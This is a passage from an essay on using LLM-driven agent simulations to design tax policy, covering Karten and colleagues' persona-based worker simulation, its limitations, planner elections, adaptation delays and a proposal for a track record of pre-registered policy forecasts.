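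Karten and colleagues also tried a version with less rational workers. Each worker has a written persona, such as an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success, and the LLM decides whether the worker is satisfied with the current tax. An LLM also chose how much utility a dissatisfied worker loses. The personas add variety, but the finding that entrepreneurs become unhappy at high workloads comes partly from a persona that already dislikes taxes. The workers' prompts also contained some of the reasoning for their decisions. One example included the statement that decreasing labour had lowered the worker's utility and that it should therefore work more.

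The researchers also acknowledge that the simulated workers' skills never change, that they adjust their hours at once, and that they can't trade. Real taxpayers can also relabel wages as dividends, move abroad or hide income, and these responses account for part of what economists measure as e. A firm facing a tax on AI use could run its models in another country, which a simulation without borders leaves out.

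In some runs, workers elect a planner each year, and Karten and colleagues suggest that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules evolve together with the economy. In a three-worker version, two workers kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year. Elections make policy respond to the workers, but Lucas was concerned with how people respond to policy. The simulation includes that response, since workers adjust their hours to each new tax, but it is only as realistic as the utility function behind it.

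The simulation is useful for testing methods of designing taxes because the researchers can calculate a good answer and see how close a method gets. They found, for example, that workers needed about 120 steps to adapt to a new tax. When the planner changed the rates every eight steps, it judged taxes before their effects were complete and reached only 62% of the best possible welfare, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps. A government that evaluates a reform after one year could make the same mistake, and unlike the researchers, it can't easily check when people have finished adapting.

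### A record for policies

Simulations could become more credible on policy if researchers used them to forecast the effects of reforms that happen after the LLM's training data end. Governments change minimum wages, local taxes and benefits every year. Researchers could publish the simulated effect beforehand and later compare it with the measured one, alongside a forecast of no change and one from a standard economic model. Predicting only the direction of each effect is a weak test. Random guessing would get at least 15 out of 20 directions right only about 2% of the time, but an economist might get 15 right without any simulation. A policy claim would also need the strictest checks on prompts and models that Ye and colleagues recommend.

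Such a record would be most useful for judging predictions about similar reforms. A simulation that had correctly predicted the effects of twenty minimum-wage rises would deserve some trust on the twenty-first. It would deserve much less on how a permanent income from the state affects people whose work nobody needs, because that would happen in a different kind of economy.

A government can still use a simulation to look for flaws in a policy, which doesn't require a forecast. Suppose officials test a draft tax on large AI operators, and several simulated firms avoid it by splitting into units just below the size limit. The officials can confirm from the text of the draft that it allows this, and change the wording, without knowing how many real firms would do it.
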